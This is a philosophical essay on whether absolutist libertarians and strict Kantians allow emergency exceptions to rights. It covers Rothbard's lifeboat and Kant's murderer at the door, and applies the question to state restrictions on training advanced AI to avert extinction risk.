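# Absolutist libertarians and catastrophe: the refusal of any emergency exception to rights

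## Absolute rights, thresholds and why AI risk tests them

Libertarians want to confine the use of force to the defence of persons and property, but they disagree about whether an emergency can justify more. Some hold that when enough lives are at stake, a government or a private person may seize property, conscript people, or do worse. Absolutists hold that certain rights must be respected whatever the consequences, so nobody may rob or kill an innocent person even to stop a disaster that will kill many more. Most absolutist libertarians follow the American economist Murray Rothbard (1926–1995). Some strict followers of Immanuel Kant reach a similar conclusion, but they start from the duties of the person who acts rather than the claims of the person who would suffer the act.

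The refusal to make emergency exceptions to justice is far older than libertarianism. Ferdinand I, a sixteenth-century Holy Roman Emperor, took as his motto the Latin for "let justice be done, though the world perish". Lord Mansfield made a similar maxim, "let justice be done, though the heavens fall", famous in 1772 in the case of James Somerset, an enslaved man who claimed his freedom in London. David Hume had already rejected the maxim in 1748, arguing that justice must give way to the public interest in extraordinary cases of necessity.

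### Negative rights, ownership and aggression

A negative right requires other people not to do something to its holder. A positive right would require them to do something for her, such as feed her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, a person's right to scratch her own nose means that she has no duty not to scratch it and that everyone else has a duty, which she may enforce, not to stop her. The holder of a negative right can waive it, as a boxer waives his right not to be hit when he agrees to a match.

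Negative rights do not require bystanders to help. Someone who watches a flood carry off a village and does nothing may be contemptible, but she has not violated the villagers' negative rights. A person can respect everyone's negative rights at once by leaving them all alone, so it is at least coherent to say that these rights have no exceptions. Positive rights would conflict whenever there was not enough help for everyone.

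Rothbard built his system on two rights, one of which is self-ownership, the claim that each person has full rights over his or her own body. In the Mises Institute's *Property and Exchange*, the second chapter of his book *For a New Liberty*, he argues for it by elimination. If people do not own themselves, either one class owns another, which treats part of humanity as subhuman, or everybody owns an equal share of everybody else. In the second case nobody could move without everyone else's permission, and "the human race would quickly perish". Rothbard concludes that people own themselves. A post on the economics site Econlib rightly objects that these alternatives ignore "an infinity of hybrid scenarios". The relevant hybrid here is full self-ownership with an exception for catastrophes. Rothbard's argument does not rule it out, so an absolute right needs some other justification.

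The other right covers things outside the body. A person comes to own an unowned thing by being the first to use it, which is called homesteading. Rothbard took the idea from John Locke, who wrote that a man who gathers acorns in the wild has mixed his labour with them and so made them his. Locke said the same of land that a man tills and plants, and Rothbard likewise counted the pioneer who first clears or fences a plot as its owner. Once owned, a thing changes hands justly only by gift or exchange.

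Having set out his theory of ownership, Rothbard could state the non-aggression principle, the rule that no one may start or threaten physical force against another's person or property. The principle depends on the theory of property. If one man snatches a watch from another, we cannot tell whether he is a thief until we know whose watch it was, because he may be taking back his own. The principle allows force in defence, so an absolutist of this kind is not a pacifist. Hoppe (1998), in *Introduction to The Ethics of Liberty*, reports that Rothbard considered ownership and the right to defend it physically inseparable.

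Rothbard, a student of the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, held governments to the same principle as private persons. He argued that taxation is robbery, just as everyone would call it robbery if a gang demanded yearly payments under threat of force. He thought regulation wronged people for the same reason, because officials threaten force against an owner who has not invaded anyone's person or property. He concluded that no state, however small, could be just.

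### Three answers to a catastrophe

Suppose that the only way to prevent a catastrophe is to violate somebody's right. May anyone do it?

A consequentialist judges a choice by the state of affairs it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the standard illustration: a surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If the killing has no other effects, a consequentialist who assesses each act separately must tell the surgeon to kill the healthy patient. Some consequentialists avoid this by assessing general rules instead of single acts. Others count violations of rights among the bad things to reduce, but that does not protect the individual either. Rawling points out in *Deontology* that a person may then have to kill an innocent man if that is the only way to keep other people from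 killing more innocent people. For a consequentialist, a catastrophe raises no new question of principle, because it only increases the amount of harm to be weighed.

Threshold deontology is the view that rights and duties bind until the harm of respecting them passes some threshold. A threshold deontologist forbids a surgeon to kill one person to save five, but may allow an official to kill one to save a city. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, describe deontologists who always give a constraint significant weight but let people override it, "especially if that is the only way to avoid catastrophe". Many readers will find this position natural. Absolutists reply that any specific threshold would be arbitrary, and they see that as a sign of a worse problem.

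An absolutist holds that rights may not be violated, whatever the size of the catastrophe. McNaughton and Rawling's example is traditional Catholic moral theology, in which one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. Rothbard called his own kind of libertarian "absolutist" and explained the word with a story about a society that executes redheads because it believes they are agents of the Devil. There are few redheads, and the rest of the public takes enormous satisfaction in the executions, so a utilitarian might approve. The absolutist libertarian opposes them, and the lost pleasure does not influence him "in the slightest". This is far too easy a test of absolutism, because a threshold deontologist would also oppose the executions, since stopping them threatens no catastrophe, and so would most people who have never heard of either theory. The story shows that rights should outweigh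 a crowd's enjoyment, but it leaves open whether they should still hold when many people's survival is at stake.

Robert Nozick, the Harvard philosopher whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) brought libertarian ideas into academic philosophy, had a more general argument. A person who accepts pain now for her own later benefit gets the benefit. When others impose the pain on her for "the overall social good", she does not, because society is not a single entity that suffers and then gains, only different people with separate lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a utilitarian need not believe in such an entity and may simply think it rational to reduce costs, whoever bears them. Even if Nozick is right, his argument shows only that people may not sacrifice one another in ordinary circumstances, which a threshold deontologist also believes. He left the question of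 catastrophe open in a footnote, where he hoped "largely to avoid" it, though Boaheng and Cooper, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarian?*, read the same footnote as permitting the violation of rights in the face of "catastrophic moral horror".

Libertarians who call rights absolute do not all mean that rights hold even in a catastrophe. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, imagines a Professor Evil who builds a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button, and reports that natural-rights theorists disagree about whether to make an exception for him. Warren therefore distinguishes absolute rights, which may be crossed only with the holder's consent, from "bounded" absolute rights, which hold without exception within certain limits, one of which is imminent moral catastrophe. On whether rights give way in a catastrophe,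 a believer in bounded rights agrees with the threshold deontologist, even if he calls himself an absolutist. Professor Evil is a relatively easy case because he is the source of the danger. An absolutist may well decide that the machine already amounts to a threat of force, which would make stopping him self-defence. The hard cases are those where the only person who can be robbed or killed to avert the disaster has done nothing to cause it.

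### Three claims inside the word "absolute"

How far a right extends is a separate question from how much it weighs. The Econlib post confuses the two when it calls Rothbard's use of "absolute" silly, asking whether I violate a man's rights by breathing on him if his self-ownership is absolute. An absolutist can deny that breath is an invasion and still hold that nothing outweighs a real one. But each hard case then tempts him to redraw what counts as an invasion, and he needs some reason for the new line besides the wish to escape the case.

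The main difficulty is that "absolute" runs together three separate claims about weight:

1. The right never lapses. However great the danger, the owner still owns, and the person whose life others want to trade still has her claim against them.
2. Violating the right is never permissible, whatever the stakes.
3. The violator always answers for it. The victim or the victim's heirs may take him to court, even if he saved a city.

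People confuse these claims without noticing, but each can stand without the others, and Rothbard did not assert them all. In *Lifeboat Situations*, a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* that also appeared in Mises Daily, he maintained that the right survives any emergency and that whoever violates it is open to prosecution, but he left it to personal morality whether a desperate man should violate it anyway. A reviewer for the Independent Institute, a libertarian research organisation, thought the book's title misleading because Rothbard offered a theory of just law, not of ethics. A violator will not necessarily be punished, because the victim may choose to forgive. Hoppe adds that the victim's claim arises under strict liability, that is, whether or not the violator was careless.

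Other combinations are possible. Kant condemned at least one desperate act that he thought no court could sensibly punish. A threshold deontologist may think it permissible to wreck one man's house to save a town and still insist that the town pay him for it. She accepts liability but drops the prohibition. This sounds close to Rothbard's view, but he holds that the owner may drive the wreckers off by force and that no law may authorise them in advance. If the threshold deontologist is right, the wreckers do no wrong, and a legislature can authorise them by statute before any town is in danger.

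That difference determines what absolutists can say about governments. An emergency power is a permission that officials hold in advance. A libertarian may sympathise with a man who breaks into a cabin in a blizzard, and even think he did the right thing, yet still refuse to give anyone a general licence to break into cabins.

### Extinction risk from AI

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI systems kill all or nearly all people. Some of those who take it seriously ask states to halt the training of the most advanced systems, or to allow it only under licence. Training is the long computation, on thousands of specialised chips, that turns data into a working model. Either policy would be enforced by threatening companies that train models without permission with fines, the seizure of their machines or prison for their managers. Such a company owns its chips, buys its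 electricity and pays willing staff, so on Rothbard's premises the officials who threaten it are initiating force, and the taxes that pay for the inspectors are also wrong.

A consequentialist would weigh the estimated harms and benefits. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, to be weighed against whatever good the systems would do, including the lives they might save. A threshold deontologist usually has trouble saying how many deaths would justify violating a right, but the death of everyone must exceed any number she could reasonably name. She still has to decide whether a small chance of extinction exceeds it too. None of these figures can persuade an absolutist, because supporters of a halt usually argue from the size of the harm, and he holds that no harm is large enough to justify violating a right.

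Extinction also challenges the foundations of the theory in a way that a shipwreck does not. Rothbard objected that mankind would die out under universal co-ownership, and Hoppe recommends self-ownership and homesteading partly because they "can at the same time assure the survival of mankind". If respecting property rights could itself end in everyone's death, this argument for them would fail in that case. A follower of Rothbard can reply that the argument concerns whole systems of rights under ordinary conditions, which are the conditions an ethic is meant for. That reply is reasonable for a lifeboat, because ordinary life resumes when the survivors reach the shore, but it would not resume after extinction.

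An absolutist who fears an AI catastrophe cannot appeal to an emergency exception, but might appeal to the non-aggression principle, which forbids threats as well as violence. A training run may not count as a threat in the relevant sense, however. Rothbard objected to Nozick that if people may use force against merely "risky" activities, there is "virtually no limit to aggression". Warren distinguishes an armed robber trying to enter a house, against whom the owner may defend himself at once, from a group of known robbers meeting for pizza, which only makes a robbery more likely. An absolutist who wants to stop a training run by force has to show that its developers already pose a threat like the armed robber's, and are not just making harm more likely.

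## Kant's island prisoner, murderer at the door and shipwrecked sailor

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) tested his principles on cases in which following the rule means somebody dies. An island people must execute a prisoner before they scatter across the world. A householder must not lie to a murderer who is hunting his friend. A shipwrecked sailor may not save himself by pushing another man off a plank. Absolutists who base their position on duties rather than ownership usually start from Kant, though he is a less reliable ally than his reputation suggests.

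Kant refuses to trade one life for others because a person has dignity rather than a price, a distinction he drew in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent. A person has no equivalent, because she can choose her own ends, and on Kant's view other things have value only because beings like her choose them. Whoever gives her up for a benefit, however large, treats her as if she had a price.

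The claim that lives have dignity and no price does not by itself forbid the surgeon from killing one patient to save five. The five have dignity too, and nothing makes up for their deaths either. We cannot settle the question by adding up lives, but we still need some other way to settle it. Kant provides one in the Formula of Humanity, the version of his basic moral law that requires us to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. The surgeon uses the healthy patient if he takes the organs, whereas if he refuses, he fails to save the five but does not use them.

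The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Right to Lie* (1986) that we treat a person as a mere means when she cannot possibly assent to what we are doing, because it works only through her ignorance or powerlessness. This holds even if she would not have minded. If you steal something I was going to give you, you have still used me, since I had no say. On this account, an absolutist can admit that five deaths are worse than one and still refuse to cause the one death.

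### The island prisoner

In *The Science of Right* (1797), his treatise on law and the state, Kant imagines an island people who unanimously decide to break up their society. One murderer is left in the prison. Kant thinks they ought to execute him before they go, so that everyone sees what his deed deserves and the people do not share the guilt for the murder. The execution will not protect the society or deter anyone in it, because the society is about to end. Kant chose the example to show that punishment is owed even when it is useless.

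The principle also protects the innocent. A court must find a man guilty before anyone may consider what good his punishment could do, so a government may not hang an innocent man to calm a riot. In the same passage Kant attacks the maxim that it is better for one man to die than for the whole people to perish, the high priest's argument for killing Jesus in the Gospel of John. But Kant's immediate target is leniency. He imagines physicians offering a condemned criminal his life if he submits to dangerous experiments and survives them. The criminal would gladly agree and the public would gain medical knowledge, but Kant says a court would reject the proposal with scorn, because justice stops being justice once people barter it away.

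The dignity argument cannot fully explain that verdict, since the criminal knows what the physicians propose and can refuse. Kant is protecting the penalty here, and a libertarian has no reason to follow him. Rothbard lets the victim decide whether to demand punishment or forgo it, whereas Kant thinks a sovereign who pardons one subject's crime against another does his subjects the greatest possible wrong.

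Kant also answers those who object to the consequences of strict justice. If justice perishes, he writes, human life "would no longer have any value in the world". That may be true of a world without any justice, but a single injustice committed to save a city would not necessarily produce such a world.

Kant himself makes an exception when there are too many people to execute. He says that all the accomplices in a murder deserve to die, but there might be so many that the state would soon run out of subjects if it executed them all. It would then fall back into the state of nature, a condition without government, courts or public justice. He adds that the spectacle of mass slaughter would deaden people's feelings. In such a "case of necessity" the sovereign may spare the accomplices and deport them instead.

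Sparing the accomplices is a real but narrow departure from "whatever the consequences". The sovereign spares the guilty without sacrificing anyone innocent, and he acts by special decree because Kant thinks no general law could provide for it. Kant's reason is that the state must survive for there to be any justice to administer, not that fewer people would die. Still, the exception is evidence against reading the island prisoner as proof that Kant ignored consequences.

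### What Kant took the maxim to license

Two years earlier, in *On the Opposition Between Morality and Politics with Respect to Perpetual Peace*, an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (Kant, 1795), Kant had commented on the motto of Ferdinand I, "let justice be done, though the world perish". He calls the saying true but somewhat boastful, and his paraphrase changes it to say that justice should reign even if all the *rascals* in the world perish from it. He says the world will not perish from having fewer evil men in it.

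He then says that the maxim does not entitle anyone to press his own right with extreme rigour, which would conflict with ethical duty, so an owner could not cite it to justify turning a freezing man away from his cabin. The maxim obliges people in power not to narrow or extend anyone's rights out of sympathy or dislike, and not to base their policies on the welfare they expect to gain. The rights of men must be sacred, he writes, "however much sacrifice it may cost the ruling power". He also lets rulers postpone a just reform while their state is in danger of conquest by its neighbours, so he did not think that justice always had to be done at once.

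It is hard to get from these examples to a view about real catastrophes. Kant says that the duty of right holds regardless of the physical consequences, and he sets no limit on how bad they may be. But he was also confident that evil destroys itself and that just conduct tends towards peace in the long run. Korsgaard connects this confidence with his religious faith, since someone who trusts that God arranged nature to reward moral effort can leave the consequences alone. An absolutist without that faith can still adopt Kant's rule, but lacks one of Kant's reasons for thinking it would never lead to ruin.

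### The shipwrecked sailor

In *The Science of Right* Kant takes up an old legal question, whether a shipwrecked man about to drown has a "right of necessity" to save himself by pushing another man off a plank. Kant says he does not. He could kill the other man in self-defence if attacked, but this man "has, in fact, done me no harm".

Kant nevertheless thinks that no criminal law can punish the sailor with death. A penal law works by threat, but the threat of a death sentence he may escape cannot outweigh his fear of drowning, which is certain unless he acts. His act is therefore blameworthy but unpunishable. Kant accuses the jurists of concluding that the sailor acted lawfully from the fact that a court would not punish him. They said that "necessity has no law", and he answers that no necessity could make a wrong lawful.

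For Kant, then, the victim keeps the right and violating it is wrong, but the violator is not always punished, at least by a criminal court. Rothbard, whose treatment of shipwrecks comes next, differs on the last two points. He insists that the violator be prosecuted and leaves the sailor to decide whether the act is moral.

Kant's reasoning about the sailor fits badly with his view of the island prisoner. He wants the prisoner executed even if the penalty is useless, but he lets the sailor go free because the threat of punishment would have been useless. A defender of Kant can reply that deterrence explains why a state threatens punishment at all, while desert settles whom it punishes once a law exists, so the sailor goes free because no valid penal law covers him. This makes the two passages consistent, but it leaves unclear why the sailor's act is not murder, since Kant also says without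 qualification that whoever commits murder must die.

The sailor's excuse is also narrower than it seems, because it depends on his own terror of imminent death and not on any good he does by killing. An official who calmly orders one person's death to save a thousand others is not in the sailor's position, so Kant's argument gives him no immunity.

### The murderer at the door

The best-known case, the murderer at the door, began as an objection by the French politician and writer Benjamin Constant. In 1796 he complained of a "German philosopher" who held that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether a friend had taken refuge in our house. According to Wood (2012), in *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy*, the editor of a German translation added a note saying that Constant had told him the philosopher was Kant. Constant thought that we owe the truth only to people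 who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, Kant (1797) accepted that his view forbids lying to the murderer at the door, and he defended that verdict. He stipulated that the householder cannot avoid answering yes or no. Kant granted that a lie would not wrong the murderer, who is unjustly forcing the answer. But he argued that it would wrong mankind in general, because a lie helps to destroy trust in declarations, and every right based on a contract depends on that trust. If the householder tells the truth and his friend dies, he has harmed the friend without wronging him, because he was not free to say anything else and the harm is therefore an accident.

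Suppose the householder says that his friend is out, and the friend really has slipped out unnoticed, so the murderer meets him in the street and kills him. Kant argues that a court may hold the householder responsible for the death, however unforeseeable it was. If he had said what he believed, that his friend was at home, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house. A householder who tells the truth is not liable for what follows. Kant thus makes liars strictly liable, much as libertarians make those who invade property strictly liable.

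Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, says that nothing else Kant wrote has put so many students off his ethics as the essay on lying. Its weak point is the claim that the householder was not free to choose. That is true only if the duty of truthfulness has no exceptions, which Constant denied. Kant's story about the neighbours does not help, because a lie could as easily turn out well by chance. His fear that lying would undermine contracts also seems misplaced, since people who know that their friends would lie to a murderer have no reason to trust them less over a loan.

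Korsgaard turns that last thought into an argument from Kant's own principles. His Formula of Universal Law forbids us to act on a maxim that could not be a law for everyone. She reads this as a test of whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone in that situation used it. Getting money by a false promise fails, since nobody would then believe such promises. Lying to the murderer passes because he hides what he is and supposes that the householder does not know, so he would expect an honest answer even if everyone always lied to murderers. Alexander Pruss disputes this in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, arguing that the Formula of Universal Law, too, commits Kant to the wrongness of all lies.

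Korsgaard's case may not match Kant's. Her argument requires a murderer in disguise, and she admits that it does not apply if he announces his purpose. Kant's householder faces an "unjust compulsion", which suggests that he knows whom he is dealing with. For that case she needs her other argument, that one may resist force with a lie just as one may resist it with force. Kant had once agreed, at least in the lecture notes his students took between 1775 and 1780, where a lie told to a dangerous man who leaves no room for silence is "a weapon of defense".

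Korsgaard thinks the Formula of Humanity forbids every lie, even one to the murderer at the door, because any lie manages another person's reason like a machine. She proposes a moral theory with two levels, modelled on John Rawls's theory of justice. In ordinary life we live up to the Formula of Humanity. When we face evil, and keeping to that formula would make us a murderer's tools, it becomes a goal to work towards, and the Formula of Universal Law determines what we may never do. She prefers this to allowing exceptions once the consequences become "very bad". On her view, the liar still has something to regret even when he was right to lie.

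Absolutists care most about whether that lower limit would hold in a catastrophe. Her examples mostly concern people who have made themselves fair targets, and none of them justifies killing a bystander. But she says the stricter formula also gives implausible answers when nature, rather than a wrongdoer, causes the trouble. In those cases the universal test, as she reads it, seems to protect the innocent only weakly, because pushing a man off a plank would save the pusher just as well if every drowning sailor did it. Unless the test includes more than she sets out in this article, a two-level Kantian would have to protect the innocent on some other basis.

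Helga Varden (2010) defends Kant without changing his theory. She argues in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door* that readers have mistaken a legal essay for an ethical one, and that Kant asks only what a court should do afterwards. On her reading, words do not in general coerce anyone, so a lie wrongs a particular person only if it damages his reputation or cheats him in a contract. The murderer has no right to the householder's information, but the friend has no enforceable right to have the householder lie for him either. If he did, anyone who ran into a house could legally force its owner to take part in the quarrel. A householder who tells the truth stays out of it and cannot be punished by a court, while one who lies helps to shape what happens next and bears the risk.

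Varden applies this to variations on the case. A householder who insincerely promises to lie for his friend and then gives him away is an accomplice in the murder. One who promised sincerely but lost his nerve is not punishable. If the two agreed on the lie and the friend ran out of the house anyway, the friend took on the risk himself. The duty of truthfulness disappears when the man at the door is a Nazi officer, because the Nazis destroyed the conditions of lawful life and did not represent a public authority. People who lied to them or fought them did not wrong them.

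This reading makes the liability rule much less grotesque, but it explains less well why Kant calls truthfulness a sacred command, or why he says that the general wrong is "much worse" than an injustice to an individual. It also doesn't tell the householder what to do, only what a judge may do to him. Kant's ethics does not obviously give him a better answer. In *Kant and the right to lie* (2011), Wood notes that Kant can count the same lie as a breach of both a duty of right and an ethical duty to oneself.

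An absolutist about killing can reject Kant's verdict on the murderer at the door without having to reject his verdicts on the other two cases. Kant's main argument in the essay is about the reliability of statements and depends little on the dignity of the friend or the murderer. An absolutist can tell the lie and still refuse to cut up one patient to save five.

### Whether a strict Kantian is a libertarian

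At first Kant sounds like an absolutist libertarian. In *The Science of Right* he recognises a single innate right, freedom, meaning independence from another person's compulsion so far as that is compatible with the same freedom for everyone. Each person is by right his own master, and force may rightfully be used against force that hinders his rightful freedom. A person's needs or wishes give him no legal claim on anyone else. A follower of Rothbard could accept nearly all of this as a version of the non-aggression principle.

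Kant and Rothbard disagree about property. For Rothbard, a pioneer owns his field whether or not a government exists. On Kant's view, as Varden sets it out, people without a state cannot settle the boundaries between their holdings or assure each other that they will respect them. Ownership becomes definite and secure only under a public authority, so people have a duty to enter a state, and those who want to enter may force the others to join them. Rothbard would call that aggression against anyone who preferred to be left alone.

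Kant says that the state may tax the rich to support people who cannot provide for their most basic needs, and that it should do this rather than rely only on voluntary gifts. He argues that the rich depend on the state for their protection and so owe something to the preservation of their fellow citizens. He also allows the state to provide for abandoned children, police public safety and inspect secret societies. Varden goes further and derives a duty of public control over economic and financial systems, so that all citizens can deal with one another as free and equal.

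A libertarian can turn the dignity argument against all this. The tax collector does not need the taxpayer's agreement, and it is hard to see why this would not count, by Korsgaard's test, as using someone through his powerlessness. Kant answers that the people must tax themselves through their deputies, and that the taxpayer had no complete title before the state existed, so there was none for the tax to violate. Whether that is a good answer depends on whether property can be complete before there is any public law. If Rothbard's homesteader already owns his field in full, the deputies rob him by voting for the tax, but otherwise the tax is one of the terms on which he owns it.

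Kant also gives the state emergency powers. When the state is in imminent danger, the sovereign may raise a forced loan, even if this departs from existing law. In a case of necessity, the police may search private houses if a higher authority approves. Subjects, however, may not depose a ruler on a plea of necessity. Kant thinks that they may complain about an unbearable abuse of supreme power but must bear it, whereas Rothbard would let them resist.

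A strict Kantian can therefore let a government take a man's money or close his dangerous business to prevent a disaster, but she cannot let it kill him for the sake of the others. Conscription is the awkward case for her, because Kant also allows the state to demand the service that a war may require, and a conscript may well die for other people's safety. Kant again justifies the burden by saying that the people impose it on themselves through their deputies. Rothbard would ask whether the conscript himself had agreed.

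## The full lifeboat and the Martian ultimatum: violating a right and answering for it

Rothbard asked about ownership and consent even in emergencies such as shipwrecks. The lifeboat chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), which also ran in Mises Daily, describes a lifeboat with eight places and more than eight people who want one. Critics used such cases to argue that no right can be inviolable, since some passengers will die whatever anyone does. Rothbard blamed this argument partly on the phrase "right to life", which suggests that one person may take another's body or property to stay alive. A right of self-ownership gives a passenger no claim on anyone else's boat, so he can drown without anyone having violated that right.

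He also objected to using a shipwreck as a test. He argued that an ethic is for life as people usually live it, and that a principle may be sound even if it causes trouble in a rare disaster. Most people think a parent should save her drowning child, and they keep that principle even though a parent with two drowning children may be able to reach only one.

The comparison is weak. The parent cannot save both children, and as the pseudonymous libertarian writer LiquidZulu points out in *An Elaboration on the Nature of Law as a Subset of Ethics*, a sensible duty of rescue extends only as far as the rescuer's abilities. The passengers can all respect the owner's right to his boat, but the critics object that some of them will die if they do. LiquidZulu also asks how anyone could draw a principled line between normal and abnormal situations. Without one, a person might as well say that different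 rules apply whenever somebody wears a red shirt. If Rothbard had relied only on the rarity of shipwrecks, he would have conceded that his theory fails in them, but he went on to apply it to the lifeboat.

### Who owns the seats

Rothbard says the struggle for the lifeboat looks like a war of all against all only when people ignore the question of who owns the boat. If the owner or his representative, such as the captain, is alive, he decides who gets a place. If he died but left rules for such a crisis, those rules hold. In either case, the owner may use any criterion, including one that Rothbard thinks immoral. If he died without leaving rules, the boat counts as abandoned, at least for the emergency, and the first eight people to reach it become the owners of their places by homesteading. People may race for the boat but not fight for it, because nobody can acquire a title by force.

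Anyone who throws a rightful occupant out of the lifeboat violates his property right and perhaps murders him. The owner, or a guard he hires, may use force on the spot to keep an intruder out. Once the survivors are ashore, the owner or the dead man's heir may prosecute. Either may instead pardon the intruder because of the unusual circumstances, but nobody can force them to.

Rothbard admits that this is harsh, but he thinks every outcome would be harsh and any other principle would be worse. "Women and children first" gives men a lesser right to their own lives, and saving "superior" minds requires somebody to decide who is superior. On that last point he quotes Lord Coleridge's judgment in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884). Two of four sailors adrift after a shipwreck had killed the cabin boy, and the survivors ate him. Coleridge rejected the plea of necessity, asking who was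 to judge such a necessity and whether to measure lives by "strength or intellect or what". He added that the plea would leave the decision to the man who benefits from the killing.

The court convicted both men of murder. Duncan Whitmore (2022) notes, in an essay also called *Lifeboat Situations*, that their final sentence was only six months in prison. Under Rothbard's rules, the boy's heirs would have decided whether to show mercy, and the Crown would have had no say.

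Rothbard is less convincing on an American case of 1842, *United States v. Holmes*. The court suggested that people in a lifeboat might justifiably kill some of their companions if they chose the victims by a fair procedure, such as drawing lots. Rothbard complains that it never explained why blind chance should be fair. His own rule also relies heavily on chance, since it favours whoever happened to be standing near the boat. He could reply that he is identifying the owners, not sharing out the seats fairly. But that reply works only if homesteading gives valid title during a shipwreck, which his critics doubt.

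Rothbard treats the plank that can hold only one shipwrecked man, a case Kant discussed, in the same way. The first man to reach it owns it "for the occasion". Finkelstein (2001), in *Two Men on a Plank*, asks what two men may do if they reach it at the same moment, when Rothbard's rule does not pick out an owner. If they own it jointly, neither may push the other off, and both drown unless one gives way. His own rule would then lead to the same result that made him reject universal co-ownership.

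### What the drowning man should do

Rothbard took the example of the plank from Eric Mack, an American libertarian philosopher whom he counts among the "contextualists". Rothbard says they hold that a man who must choose between his own life and another's property, or even another's life, may morally save himself, and that the other man's right then ceases to exist. Their difficulty goes back partly to the novelist Ayn Rand. In *Honoring Ayn Rand*, Mack (2004) says she believed both that nobody ought to sacrifice his own well-being and that nobody may impose sacrifices on others. If the plank can hold only one man, it is hard to see how the second man can follow both principles.

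Rothbard replies that the contextualists have confused personal morality with political ethics, which deals only with the proper use of force. Whether Smith, the excluded passenger, should seize a seat or die heroically is a question of personal morality, and political ethics covers only whether he violates someone's right by seizing it. For Rothbard, Smith is a criminal even if he is right to save himself. Rothbard adds that Mack has only shown a conflict between rights and self-interest, which troubles only egoists. That is a fair reply to Mack, but it would not cover a Smith who seized the seat for somebody else's child. In that case, Rothbard would have to rely on the distinction between personal morality and political ethics.

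So the chapter supports everything implied by calling rights "absolute" except that violating a right is never permissible. In a footnote, Rothbard cites the philosopher Herbert Morris for a similar view, that even when a person might be morally justified in invading a right, he has still invaded it and others may punish him.

An obvious objection is that this tells us who is liable but not what to do. LiquidZulu, who otherwise follows Rothbard closely, thinks that a right people should sometimes violate is not a right. On this view, there cannot be one "ought" for politics and another for personal life, because Smith would then have to both take the seat and leave it alone. Mack's later *Individualism and Libertarian Rights* (2009) similarly describes rights as restricting what other people may permissibly do. If Jones has a right to the seat, it seems to follow that Smith may not take it,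 and that Rothbard has already answered the question he set aside.

I think Rothbard can answer the charge of contradiction. A woman may break a promise to a friend to take an injured stranger to hospital, and still owe the friend something for it. In the same way, saying that Smith has no right to the seat may mean only that Jones can resist him and later sue him, which leaves open whether Smith has good enough reasons to try to take it. This position is intelligible but less neutral than it looks, because it settles what everyone else in the boat may do and leaves only Smith's choice to his conscience. The friend may not use force to keep the woman to her promise, but Jones may throw Smith back into the sea. A bystander may help Jones do this, but becomes an accomplice if he helps Smith.

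Rothbard also seems less neutral than the chapter suggests. LiquidZulu reads him as granting the contextualists' moral claim only for the sake of argument, and notes that in another work of 1982, on air pollution, Rothbard called law a set of "ought" propositions. He went further in 1988, when he answered a question that *Liberty*, a libertarian magazine, had put to its readers about a shopping-centre guard who can stop a man with a bomb only by shooting through the man's hostage. In his reply, which Kinsella (2026) reproduces in *The Liberty Magazine Polls*, Rothbard asks us to imagine a second guard, whom the hostage has hired to protect her. That guard would have to shoot the first, who is now the most immediate threat to her life. Rothbard concludes that nobody may commit aggression against an innocent victim "regardless of excuse or alibi".

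Taken literally, that adds the missing claim that violating a right is never permissible. But a magazine comment is weak evidence, and this one may be about what the law should allow. Rothbard also writes there that everyone is obligated to defend every innocent person's rights, which would be a positive duty of the kind his system does not allow. He was arguing against shooting hostages and may not have meant to settle what a drowning man should do.

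### A shipwreck with years of warning

Smith has a few minutes, and nobody can build him another boat. Rothbard relies on this when he says that no solution could be humane. But some catastrophes can be foreseen years ahead. A town may know that the river will flood it within a decade, and people have worried about extinction risk from AI for a long time. Such dangers have become part of the normal life for which Rothbard wanted to frame an ethic, so he cannot dismiss them with the maxim that hard cases make bad law.

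His followers have a reasonable answer. Rothbard says in a footnote that free markets make people richer and so leave fewer occasions to fight over scarce means of survival, though he admits that this does not settle what justice requires. Whitmore observes that many emergencies result from carelessness. If a lost hiker could lawfully break into a cabin, more hikers would set out unprepared. He suggests insurance, including policies that compensate third parties when a desperate policyholder invades their property. The more warning people have, the more they can arrange by contract, such as buying more lifeboats or persuading the owner to publish his rules, so that nobody needs to steal a seat.

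This works where each person can protect himself or where the owner is willing to sell. But if a flood wall can only be built on a field whose owner refuses every offer, ten years of warning may leave the town no better off than ten minutes. Rothbard's distinction does not help the town much either. Officials who plan to seize the field next spring, unlike Smith, have time to deliberate, consult a lawyer and hold a vote. Their decision is political, so it would be odd to leave it to personal morality, as Rothbard does in the lifeboat case. He would tell them that no law can authorise the seizure.

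A comparison with Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who was for a few years one of the Nazi regime's leading lawyers, shows why liability matters. Schmitt argued that a state could not cope with emergencies if rights were fully absolute. But the Mises Institute's *Carl Schmitt and Murray Rothbard* points out that, like Rothbard, he thought a suspended right continued to exist. Schmitt, however, wanted a leader to decide when there was an emergency. A dictator can readily agree that rights survive an emergency if he decides when it ends and nobody can sue him afterwards. Rothbard gives no one the power to declare an emergency, and he makes anyone who violates a right in one answer to the victim in court.

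### Block's Martians

The lifeboat is a comparatively easy case for an absolutist. If Smith throws Jones out, one man dies instead of another, so respecting Jones's right does not increase the number of deaths. Walter Block, an economist at Loyola University New Orleans and a follower of Rothbard, has devised cases where the violation is small and the gain is large. In one, which Whitmore quotes, a man falls off a balcony on the 25th floor and catches a flagpole on the 15th, and the flagpole's owner orders him to let go. Block and Whitmore agree that the man commits aggression if he climbs in through her apartment.

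Kinsella (2025), in *Núñez, Flagpole Libertarianism*, quotes an article in which Juan I. Núñez attacks this reasoning by taking it to its limit. Núñez mocks the view that a true libertarian would refuse to steal a penny to stop aliens from destroying the world.

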